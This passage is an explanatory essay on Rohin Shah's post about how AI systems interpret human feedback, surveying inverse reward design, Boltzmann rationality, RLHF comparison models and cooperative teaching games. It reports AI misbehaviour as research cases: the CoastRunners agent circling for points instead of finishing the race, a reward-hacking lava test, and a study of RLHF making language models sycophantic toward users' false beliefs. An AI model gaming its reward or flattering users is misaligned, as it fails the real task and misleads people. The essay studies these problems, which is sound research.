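# Rohin Shah's "The human side of interaction": how an AI system should read human feedback

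## What the post argues

"The human side of interaction" is a short post by Rohin Shah about how an AI system should interpret human feedback and how people should give that feedback. Shah published it on 24 January 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to build AI systems that do what people want. He was then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, in his fifth year according to the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*. The post is part of the series *Value Learning*, which examines whether AI systems could learn what people value and whether that would be a workable way to make them safe.

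### Background

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour. Engineers build or train an AI system to get as high a score as it can, so the rule has to reflect what they want. Such a rule is hard to write, and even small errors can lead to bad results when a capable system maximises the score. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine instead observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that the person seems to be pursuing. If a driver slows down outside every school, the machine might infer that the driver's reward function heavily penalises speed near children.

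Shah separates two possible goals of this kind of learning. The first, ambitious value learning, which he defines in *What is ambitious value learning?*, means learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about. (Utility function and reward function mean much the same thing here.) A system that maximised this function well could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah treats ambitious value learning as an answer to the theoretical question of how to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system. For that purpose he assumes unlimited computing power and data, including records of what a person would do in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far.

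*What is narrow value learning?* (10 January 2019) describes a more modest goal, which is to produce behaviour that people want in some domain, without expecting the result to generalise to novel circumstances. The simplest version is imitation, but a machine that only imitates its supervisor cannot outperform her. It can if it learns from her preferences between behaviours, since she can often judge a performance that she could not give herself. The domain can be as small as which food someone likes or as large as someone's life goals and how to reach them. Shah admits that his two definitions are not parallel, because the ambitious one concerns how to define good behaviour and the narrow one concerns the behaviour a system actually shows. If narrow value learning covered every possible input, it would amount to ambitious value learning plus some method of getting a machine to act on the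 result. He says that nearly all existing work on learning people's preferences, including most work on IRL, has narrow aims.

In "Human-AI Interaction", posted nine days before "The human side of interaction", Shah argued that a system that has learned only narrowly will need more guidance when circumstances change. His example was programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles with no sensors. A programmer who could predict the weather, the movements of every other vehicle, the friction of each stretch of road and the exact effect of each turn of the wheel could, in principle, work out all the controls beforehand. In practice, the predictions would be slightly off and the errors would compound. A car with sensors can notice that it has drifted and correct its course. Control theory, the mathematics of such systems, supports this intuition. For motion tasks, engineers can build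 feedback controllers that are guaranteed to reach the goal safely even if an adversary pushes the vehicle, as long as the size of the pushes is bounded. Without feedback, for any given plan there is typically some push that defeats it.

A utility function fixed in advance is like the car without sensors. It has to prescribe the right behaviour in every future environment, including ones nobody has thought of, while new technology keeps changing what people want. Fresh data about people's wishes would serve as the sensors. Shah asks only that any proposal for aligning AI have some way of taking in what people want when circumstances have changed radically. He does not require a machine to consult people every few moments or to have a special channel for their answers. He also notes that the analogy is imperfect, because the driver knows that the destination is Los Angeles, whereas people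 do not fully know what they want.

A second disanalogy, which leads directly to the later post, is that a car's engineers know what a speedometer reading means, while nobody has a comparable way to interpret human feedback.

The terms "literal" and "pragmatic" come from the study of language. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice: "some of the apples are red". Literally, the sentence is true even if every apple is red. Yet most listeners conclude that some of the apples are not red, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". Recent models of this inference start with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. A speaker then chooses words to convey a meaning to that listener, and a pragmatic listener infers which meaning would have led the speaker to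 choose those words.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer of a reward function as the speaker. A machine that reads the reward function literally takes it as a full definition of what the designer wants in every situation. If the machine reads it pragmatically, it treats the function as evidence and has to infer what the designer probably meant, given the situation the designer had in mind when writing it.

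### The argument

Shah begins "The human side of interaction" by noting that the previous posts dealt with the machine. He then asks what we should say about the people if we build a system that asks them for feedback.

Shah starts with the popular story in which someone gives an AI system a reward function that counts paperclips, and the system maximises paperclips at the expense of everything else. (He suspects that this was not the story's original point, but uses this version because it has become so common.) The usual moral is that the person wrote down a bad goal. Shah instead treats the reward function as feedback from a person, which the system misinterpreted by using it as though it encoded the best behaviour in all possible environments. He says a moment's thought shows that no reward function does this, because its designer will have failed to consider many cases. Another person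 given the same instruction would have understood that.

One can object that such a machine has not misunderstood anyone, because it has no view about its designer's wishes and only maximises a number. Shah's summary of the post in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (Shah, 2019), sent out on 29 January, suggests how he would answer. He writes that treating a reward function as a description of optimal behaviour everywhere is "what we currently do implicitly". The "we" matters because it is builders who choose the literal reading, mostly without noticing, when they hand a reward function to an optimiser. The retold paperclip story is therefore best taken as a proposal to build a system that treats the function as evidence about something further. Someone must still build a machine that aims at whatever the evidence points to, and the post does not go into how.

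Shah then generalises, writing that one major free variable in any explicit feedback mechanism is "what semantics the AI system should attach to the human feedback", or how the system should interpret what a person tells or shows it. Reward functions, demonstrations and preferences all need an assumption about this. For reward functions, one candidate assumption, from inverse reward design, is that people tend to write functions that work well in the environment where they test them. For demonstrations, researchers usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the better an action is, the more likely people are to choose it, and that all their errors are noise.

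When a person compares two pieces of an AI system's work and picks the first, it may be better, or it may only have looked better because the person could not see everything the system had done. The recorded preference is the same in both cases, so a system that learns from it has to make some assumption about what it means, even if its builders never considered the question. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling what the evaluator believes the AI system did, so as to interpret the evaluator's feedback better.

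Shah then turns from the machine to what he calls the human policy, the way a person decides what feedback to give. People can learn to give the kind of feedback a machine is built to interpret. He notes that this already happens to some extent, since AI researchers learn to write reward functions that produce the behaviour they want. He compares the problem to human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. On this view, direct programming, reward functions, comparisons, rankings and demonstrations are successive attempts to give people better tools for controlling a machine. He adds that people might also need to be more careful than they naturally would be, at least for a while, so that the machine learns careful habits from them.

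Near the end, Shah turns from systems with a dedicated algorithm for handling feedback to systems without one. He suggests that a sufficiently powerful imitator of people could learn the meaning people give to one another's speech without a designer specifying any assumptions. He thinks the same holds for iterated amplification and debate, two proposals for training AI systems that learn how humans reason. Shah writes that such methods "may not face the problem" of giving feedback a meaning.

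The post closes by summarizing two points. The first is that if we treat the interaction between person and machine explicitly, the machine must make some assumption about what the person's feedback means. The second is that the person should give feedback that the machine will interpret correctly. The newsletter version drops the "if" from the first point: "Any feedback that the AI system gets must be interpreted using some assumption." I don't think this reflects a change of mind in the five days between the two, since the newsletter goes on to say that amplification and debate would by default learn to interpret feedback as humans do.

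 The two versions fit together if an absorbed interpretation still counts as an assumption, one that nobody chose.

The post's claims are modest, and it contains no formal model or experiment. Shah reports that the usual practice is to model human errors as noise and that some papers do otherwise, but he does not say that human feedback is free of noise or that this practice is always a mistake. He also mentions a major argument against ambitious value learning, which is that every assumption about people will be misspecified, meaning that it will fail to match how they really behave, so no machine can infer the "one true utility function". He declines to extend this argument to humbler aims. He thinks an imperfect assumption might plausibly let a machine learn some values, at least as well as people learn them from each other.

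### Would it help to watch what people do?

In the comments under the post, a reader proposed a way around the problem. The reader argued that people are notoriously bad at explaining why they do what they do, so a machine should pay attention to their behaviour and treat their explicit feedback as just one more source of information, much as a lie tells us something about the liar. Instead of an explicit reward function, the reader imagined a kind of Turing test, which a machine would pass by fitting in until people recognised it as one of their own. The respondent agreed that feedback need not be taken at face value, but said the hard question is how to interpret it, since a literal interpretation will not work. They also said the proposed test sounded like imitation learning.

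The reply seems right about what people say, because a listener can't learn anything from a lie without some idea of why the speaker is lying. But the reader mainly suggested relying on behaviour, which one might hope is easier to interpret.

An earlier post in the same series, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, gives a reason to doubt it. The post describes a world with three buttons and an agent called H, which presses the first button, B(0), repeatedly. If an outsider presses a button called X, H switches to B(1), and another press of X switches H back. After many turns H shuts off, and its program does nothing else. Three accounts of what H wants fit every button press. H may want to press B(0), in which case X overrides its wishes. It may want to press B(1), in which case X releases it from a constraint. Or it may always do what it wants, and X changes what that is. More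 observation can't show which account is right, because they differ over which of H's actions are mistakes, and the record of presses doesn't contain that information.

The same problem arises with people. When Daniel Filan interviewed Shah for the podcast AXRP (2020), he said that to work out what people are trying to do, a machine has to work out how they are trying to do it. Shah agreed, and gave hyperbolic discounting as an example of a human bias. This is a tendency to value the future less than could plausibly be called rational. Someone who never saves for retirement may not care much about her old age, or she may care a great deal and keep putting it off, and her bank statements would look the same in both cases.

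In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, another reader suggested that a machine first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and learn the rest from the lives they would prefer. Shah replied that this assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most of its kind but could still be wrong. The reader under the later post wanted to trust deeds over words instead. Both proposals rest on assumptions about where people go wrong, which can't be derived from the data.

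The only real way to avoid needing a theory of people's mistakes is to have the machine merely copy what people do, so that it need not work out what they want. But it will then copy their mistakes too, which leads to the ceiling on imitation described above. A commenter under *What is narrow value learning?* pointed out a less obvious problem with copying. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the machine can predict the details of X but not of Y. A pure copier will do X half the time and botch its attempts at Y the other half. A machine using IRL can do better because it assumes something about why people act. It can infer that X must be acceptable, since otherwise the person would not do it, and stick to X.

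Learning what people want from their behaviour still requires a way to interpret that behaviour, and Shah describes three sources for it. Designers can write the interpretation into the machine. People can learn to give feedback that suits the interpretation the machine already has. Or the machine can learn the interpretation from people, by learning how they understand one another. Shah presents these as complementary, and expects that people will need some training as overseers even if the machine has learned to interpret them as another person would.

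## Writing the interpretation into the machine

Designers can decide how a machine will interpret feedback before anyone has given any. The best argument for doing so is that, with a good assumption, the machine can identify where a person's feedback stops being reliable. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the clearest example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to encounter only dirt and grass, so she tests her reward function on those. When the robot encounters lava, her function gives it an accidental score, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into the lava.

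IRD replaces the literal reading with an assumption about Alice. She is likely to write a particular proxy reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, where "good" means good by her intended reward. As a formula:

P(proxy | intended, training) ∝ exp(β × expected intended reward of the behaviour the proxy produces)

To use the formula, the machine takes a candidate for the intended reward, works out how a robot pursuing the proxy would behave in training, and scores that behaviour by the candidate. The exponential turns the score into a weight. Dividing by the total weight of all the proxies Alice might have written gives the probability that she would write this one if the candidate were what she intended. The parameter β measures how good a designer she is. If β is 0, she writes reward functions at random, and the machine can learn nothing about her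 intention from the one she chose. If β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write one proxy as another that leads to behaviour worth one point less to her, and if β is 3, about 20 times. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each candidate is, given the proxy Alice actually wrote.

Because there was no lava in training, scoring lava differently would not have changed the robot's behavior there. Alice was therefore equally likely to write her proxy under any intended rewards that differ only in how they score lava, so the machine's uncertainty about lava stays the same as at the start. That is the right conclusion to draw from her work. She only has to check how the robot behaves in the environment in front of her, without foreseeing every other one.

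The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a planning problem for every proxy Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut. The machine computes how the proxy would make it behave in training, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations. This treats a reward function as a compact way of showing a robot how to behave in one particular environment.

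### The boat race

Shah illustrates this with a boat race. A designer gives a boat the reward "maximise score" in a training environment where scoring well also wins the race. Suppose the machine initially assigns a 50% probability to the designer having meant "score" and 50% to "win". Both rewards produce the same training run. If they are also the only two rewards she could have written, she was equally likely to write "score" whichever she meant, so seeing "score" leaves each probability at 50%.

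Now the boat enters a new course where it can pile up points by going round in circles. The values here are invented:

| | Value under "score" | Value under "win" | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Finishing | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

A machine that is uncertain what its designer meant will still loop if it maximises the average reward across the possible meanings, because that amounts to planning with a single, averaged reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the behaviour whose worst-case reward was highest, which here is finishing.

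But a worst-case planner can change its plan when the zero point of a reward function moves, and it shouldn't, because the zero point is arbitrary. If we add 5 to both values under "win", looping is worth 5 and finishing 6. Under "win", finishing is still better by one point, but the worst cases are now 5 for looping and 4 for finishing, so the cautious planner loops.

The remedy is to measure every value against a reference point. Suppose the reference is finishing the race, as the boat did in training. Looping then gains 6 under "score" and loses 1 under "win", while finishing scores 0 under both, so the planner finishes the race no matter what constant anyone adds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward the environment offered overall. Training behaviour worked best,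 probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation. The designers therefore have to write in a second assumption about what the machine should do by default when it is uncertain.

The real boat had a different history from Shah's. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, even though it caught fire and crashed into other boats.

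The agent learned to loop in the same game OpenAI was training it on. Shah's version adds an earlier environment in which scoring and winning went together. The change matters because IRD assumes that whatever behaviour the proxy produced in training is what the designers wanted. In OpenAI's original game, IRD would have counted the looping as evidence that the designers wanted looping, when they had in fact assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. IRD protects a designer who checked the training behaviour but could not foresee a new environment. It can make things worse if the designer didn't check.

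### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on Alice's problem in simulation, using maps made of squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and they measured the share of runs in which the robot entered it. In the easier versions, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received 50 raw numbers for each square and had no built-in lava detector.

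Robots that combined IRD with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, including in the harder versions. They also did better on a form of reward hacking in which lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot could not tell which one Alice's reward depended on, and it went to a target on which both agreed. All the robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as target before the robot could take its uncertainty into account.

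These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that the assumptions hold for people. No human designer took part. The rewards were linear, meaning weighted sums of features, and IRD can find the intended reward only if the candidates include it or something close to it. The model of the designer's errors was also simple, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors for later work. A robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will also avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in their example.

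They expected the way forward to be asking the designer more questions. Liampas (2023) built a version of this in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The machine collects a batch of new environments and asks which of several reward functions does best in each. It plans cautiously while it is still learning, and in simulation it adapted quickly to features it had not met before. Such a machine need not keep avoiding an unfamiliar feature that turns out to be good, such as a pot of gold. The questions give it more evidence, but it still needs an assumption because it interprets every answer with a formula like IRD's.

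### Mistakes as noise

IRD's model of Alice is an instance of Boltzmann rationality. For a demonstration, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, where the value counts what the action brings now and what the person could get afterwards by acting optimally. For a choice between two options, the formula becomes:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

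If the two options are equally good, each wins half the time. With β at 1, an option that is one point better wins about 73% of the time, and one that is three points better wins about 95% of the time.

In his AXRP interview, Shah called Boltzmann rationality "pretty reasonable", although he had earlier written a paper trying to improve on it. He said a model of a person needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one. The first requirement prevents a single slip from ruling out the true reward, and the second makes behaviour evidence about the reward. Boltzmann rationality meets both requirements and assumes little else.

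The model cannot represent a person who usually gets something wrong. As long as β is above zero, it assumes that people choose the better option more than half the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and 70% choose the confident one because it sounds more authoritative. With β at 1, the machine infers that the confident answer is better by about 0.85 points. The margin of error on the 70% is about nine percentage points either way after 100 comparisons and about one after 10,000, so the extra data make the machine more certain of a preference that people don't have.

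Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several short nights. Anyone who has written a paper will see that the student underestimated the work. A model that treats errors as noise can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

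*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action to make mistakes in the right proportions. The paper studies people who are still learning what works. It finds that if we assume only that the learner's regret vanishes over time, we can recover the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more about the person's preferences. It also proves bounds on the error in the inferred reward under Boltzmann rationality, a stronger assumption that gives more information but is less true of people.

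One natural response is to build people's real biases into how the machine interprets their behaviour, and this can work very well. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a choice near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so the choice reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows an observer where it is. If the machine correctly models the person as an optimist, it can learn more than it could from a rational person.

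But the machine has to know which biases a person has. If it wrongly decides that the graduate student is a hyperbolic discounter, who overvalues the near future, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine it deleting the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again. People have too many biases, and these vary too much from task to task, for anyone to list them all correctly. *Value Learning* devotes two early posts to this argument that every assumption will be misspecified.

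### Learning the biases

If designers cannot list the biases, perhaps a machine can learn them. Shah and colleagues tried this in the 2019 paper. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the person's goals and surroundings into actions. The planner contains all the biases, and the machine tries to learn both parts from behaviour.

As the three-button example showed, this is impossible without further assumptions. In the worst case, the machine gets the person's wishes exactly backwards, because someone who is excellent at getting what she wants behaves just like someone who is perfectly bad at getting the opposite. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal.

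Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated people in 14 by 14 grids, with seven rewarded squares in each. Some of these people planned optimally, some were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident, and some discounted the future hyperbolically. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network served as the planner. The machine inferred a reward function, and they measured how much of the true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred one.

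| What the machine assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Same planner across tasks, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner across tasks, people close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner across tasks, nothing more | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Shah told AXRP that he had expected the known rewards to help much more than they did. The last row shows that the impossibility result matters in practice as well as in theory.

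However, the neural network planned poorly, and this lost more reward than learning the biases gained. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning method that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the machine recovered 98.1% of the reward for the optimal person, against roughly 87% with the learned planners. The exact method also beat both learned planners for every biased person without noise, recovering between 87.5% and 98.9%, even though it wrongly assumed those people were near-optimal. For two of the noisy types, it recovered only 8.7%.

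So a false assumption can be nearly harmless or ruinous, depending on how it is false. This gives some support to Shah's view, in the 2019 post, that an imperfect assumption might still let a machine learn some values. The support is limited because the goal in the test was easier to identify than most human goals. As Shah explained to AXRP, success mostly depended on finding the single best square in the grid, and a short-sighted person who eventually walks to that square reveals which one it is.

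### Training on comparisons

The two-option formula matters today mainly because developers use it to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In this setting, the formula is usually called the Bradley–Terry model, and developers typically keep β fixed, as though every comparison were equally reliable. Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues, who organised a 2024 workshop, wrote in *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* that current methods mostly rest on "highly questionable assumptions" about what feedback means.

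Sometimes no set of scores can fit people's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. It also cites a proof that when raters want different things, pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the mixture of preferences among them. That requires rankings of three or more answers.

Even a perfect fit does not guarantee that the learned reward is right. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs, assuming that developers have unlimited data and that raters' choices fit the formula exactly. If those choices favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds, the learned reward does too, and even mild training on it makes the model agree more. More statistical checking against the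 same raters would not uncover this fault, because it lies in what the scores represent.

To see how common such a lean is, Shapira and colleagues took questions that contained a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user became more frequent on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less frequent on the rest. These results don't by themselves prove that biased raters caused the lean, but they confirm the second half of the mechanism.

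A large pool of raters helps only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that bias from raters' distress could remain after their ratings are pooled when shared working conditions push many of them in the same direction. Its numbers are illustrative and still need testing.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) keep the formula but give each comparison its own β. A second language model estimates how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and a high probability lowers β, so the comparison counts for less. They tested this on questions designed to trigger such biases, with simulated raters who picked the biased answer three times out of four. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after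 training with a varying β.

This large improvement depends on the judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it performed close to chance. The method still relies on an assumption about where people go wrong, which is now built into the judge. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. That defence is reasonable for textbook fallacies, but it would not cover questions on which people simply disagree.

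In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead divide β up by feature. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may carefully keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a person. The robot looks for features that the teaching covered badly, discards what it seemed to learn about them, and asks the teacher to compare movements that differ in those features. In simulation, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

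The robot can also tell the teacher which feature to look at. In a user study, these explanations and the better-aimed questions each improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. When the robot names a feature, the formula sets β to zero for all the others. This is correct only if the teacher ignored them, as the robot asked.

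## Asking people to adapt to the machine

If a machine will interpret feedback in a fixed way, people can learn to give feedback that suits it. With inverse reward design, they have to learn to test thoroughly in the training environment, and with inverse reinforcement learning, to give demonstrations that are optimal in themselves.

Machines could pick up careful habits from their overseers. Shah's example is preserving option value, which means keeping choices open while unsure what people want. To teach this, the overseers would have to think hard about consequences, avoid risks and keep their own options open. Suppose an office worker is showing a machine how to tidy a shared drive. She would normally delete old folders, but for the demonstration she moves them to an archive. A machine that assumes she acts optimally will conclude that keeping the folders is worth the space.

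Shah adds that the details depend strongly on the learning method, and that the best behaviour towards a machine running inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is very different from the best behaviour in cooperative IRL (CIRL).

### Why it pays to teach

CIRL is a game with two players, a person and a robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a model of how a machine could come to act on a person's values. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games. At each step both players see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward:

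R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, that together maximize expected total reward.

The person has a reason to teach the robot, even though the rules don't require it. The robot's actions earn reward for her too, so she gains when it understands her better. Ordinary IRL leaves this out because it assumes that she acts as if the robot were not there. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach the robot to make it. She would teach it more by showing it where the spare coffee is and explaining what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long.

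Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the point with an example. A person makes two items, which can be two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, instead of one of each, worth 1. If she does, a robot that expects her to act as if alone will conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 points, but the robot will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50 points to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

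One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 points in total, whatever θ is. Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92 × (1 − θ) points. The mixed choice is therefore better than staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry better than paperclips when θ is below about 0.55.

This complicates the advice to give an IRL machine optimal demonstrations. The robot in the example runs IRL, which assumes an optimal demonstration, yet the person does best by giving a slightly worse one. The robot wrongly infers that she likes both items equally, and this makes it more useful to her. So the feedback a machine will interpret correctly does not always get the best result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstration.

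In a full CIRL game the robot also knows that the person may be teaching, so her actions can carry more information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this in a cooking game. A person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and cannot tell the robot which. In each turn, the person and the robot can each add one ingredient or none.

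If the person acts as IRL assumes, she picks at random among the ingredients her meal needs. Bread and meat go into both meals, so her first move often doesn't show which one she wants. In the CIRL solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting gets no cooking done, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes if she wanted soup. A machine running ordinary IRL would treat her waiting as a mistake, which is the difference Shah had in mind.

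With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the CIRL pair made the right meal every time, while the IRL pair failed in up to half of the games. Malik and colleagues also simulated people who made errors. The pair still succeeded more than 90% of the time when these people taught. When the person did not teach, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was otherwise rational and about 40% if not.

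In these results, programs play the person's part. A small pilot study gave some encouraging signs that real people teach too, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary. Coordination is also a problem, because the optimal pair of policies assumes that both players have agreed beforehand how to understand each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that we clearly can't program people to follow such an agreement, but that working it out might help train them to teach better.

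### When the person is not teaching

A robot that expects to be taught can misread a person who isn't teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches someone walk and tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that pavement is always allowed. If grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes grass or pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

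Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is not teaching, she was certain to take the pavement if grass is forbidden and had a 1/2 chance of taking it if grass is allowed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that grass is forbidden is now 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, since otherwise she would have walked on it. It will then be certain and wrong whenever grass is allowed and a person who isn't teaching happens to take the pavement.

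Milli and Dragan call the robot "literal" when it assumes the person is not trying to teach it. They don't mean that it takes a reward function literally, since both of their robots treat what a person does as evidence about what she wants.

To compare the possible pairings, suppose we penalise the robot by the square of the difference between its probability that grass is forbidden and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. If grass is forbidden half the time, the average penalties are:

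| | Person teaches | Person does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes teaching | 0 | 1/4 |
| Robot assumes no teaching | 1/18 | 1/6 |

Both robots can be wrong about the person, but wrongly assuming that she is teaching costs more than four times as much. Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking, apart from possible ties, holds in every game in which person and robot share a payoff. If U is that payoff, with the person's behaviour first and the robot's assumption second, then:

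U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, none) ≥ U(none, none) ≥ U(none, teaching)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. A robot that assumes teaching plays the best reply to a teacher, so no other robot does better with her.
2. A teacher adapts her behaviour to a robot that assumes no teaching, so with that robot she does at least as well as someone who does not teach.
3. A robot that assumes no teaching plays the best reply to someone who is not teaching, so no other robot does better with her.

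The second step only requires the person to do no worse than she would by ignoring the robot, so she doesn't have to be a perfect teacher.

They then turned to data that the psychologist Mark Ho and others had collected from 60 people in 2016. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour could either be safe or take away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people earned money only for their own points. The experimenters told the others that a learner would watch their demonstration and they would also earn money for the learner's points.

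As the theorem predicts, robots did worse when they wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when they wrongly assumed that people were not. But with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed no teaching did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, which the theorem does not predict. One reason is that only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone who was not teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. The robot that assumed teaching would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

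The robot's guesses did not improve when the researchers gave it a better model of people, a mixture of the two models that predicted the teachers' behaviour far better. Predicting what people do is a different task from inferring what they want, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other. The researchers illustrate this with a small example, which we can picture as people at a junction.

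Each person has goal A or goal B, and the robot starts by treating the two as equally likely. Only people with goal A turn left, only people with goal B turn right, and either may go straight on. Of nine people, three have goal A, and one of them goes straight on. Six have goal B, and two of them go straight on. Two models of this behaviour correctly predict that a third of people with goal A go straight on. The first also correctly predicts a third for goal B, while the second predicts two thirds. The observed behaviour is four times as probable under the first model. But when someone goes straight on, a robot using the first model still considers the goals equally likely, while one using the second gives goal B a probability of 2/3. Two of the three people who went straight on had goal B, so the second model gives better inferences about goals even though it predicts behaviour less well.

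The example works because the robot's starting odds are wrong. Goal B is twice as common as goal A in this group, and a robot with the correct odds would have reached 2/3 with the accurate model. The second model's error happens to cancel the error in the odds. That makes the result less paradoxical, but designers who test a model of people only on how well it predicts them would miss both errors. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots that people find easier to teach may be better, which is close to Shah's idea of giving people better tools.

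### How people use praise and punishment

People also teach by rewarding and punishing. A machine can treat a reward as something to collect, as reinforcement learning does, or as a sign that the action was correct. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which interpretation people intend when they teach this way.

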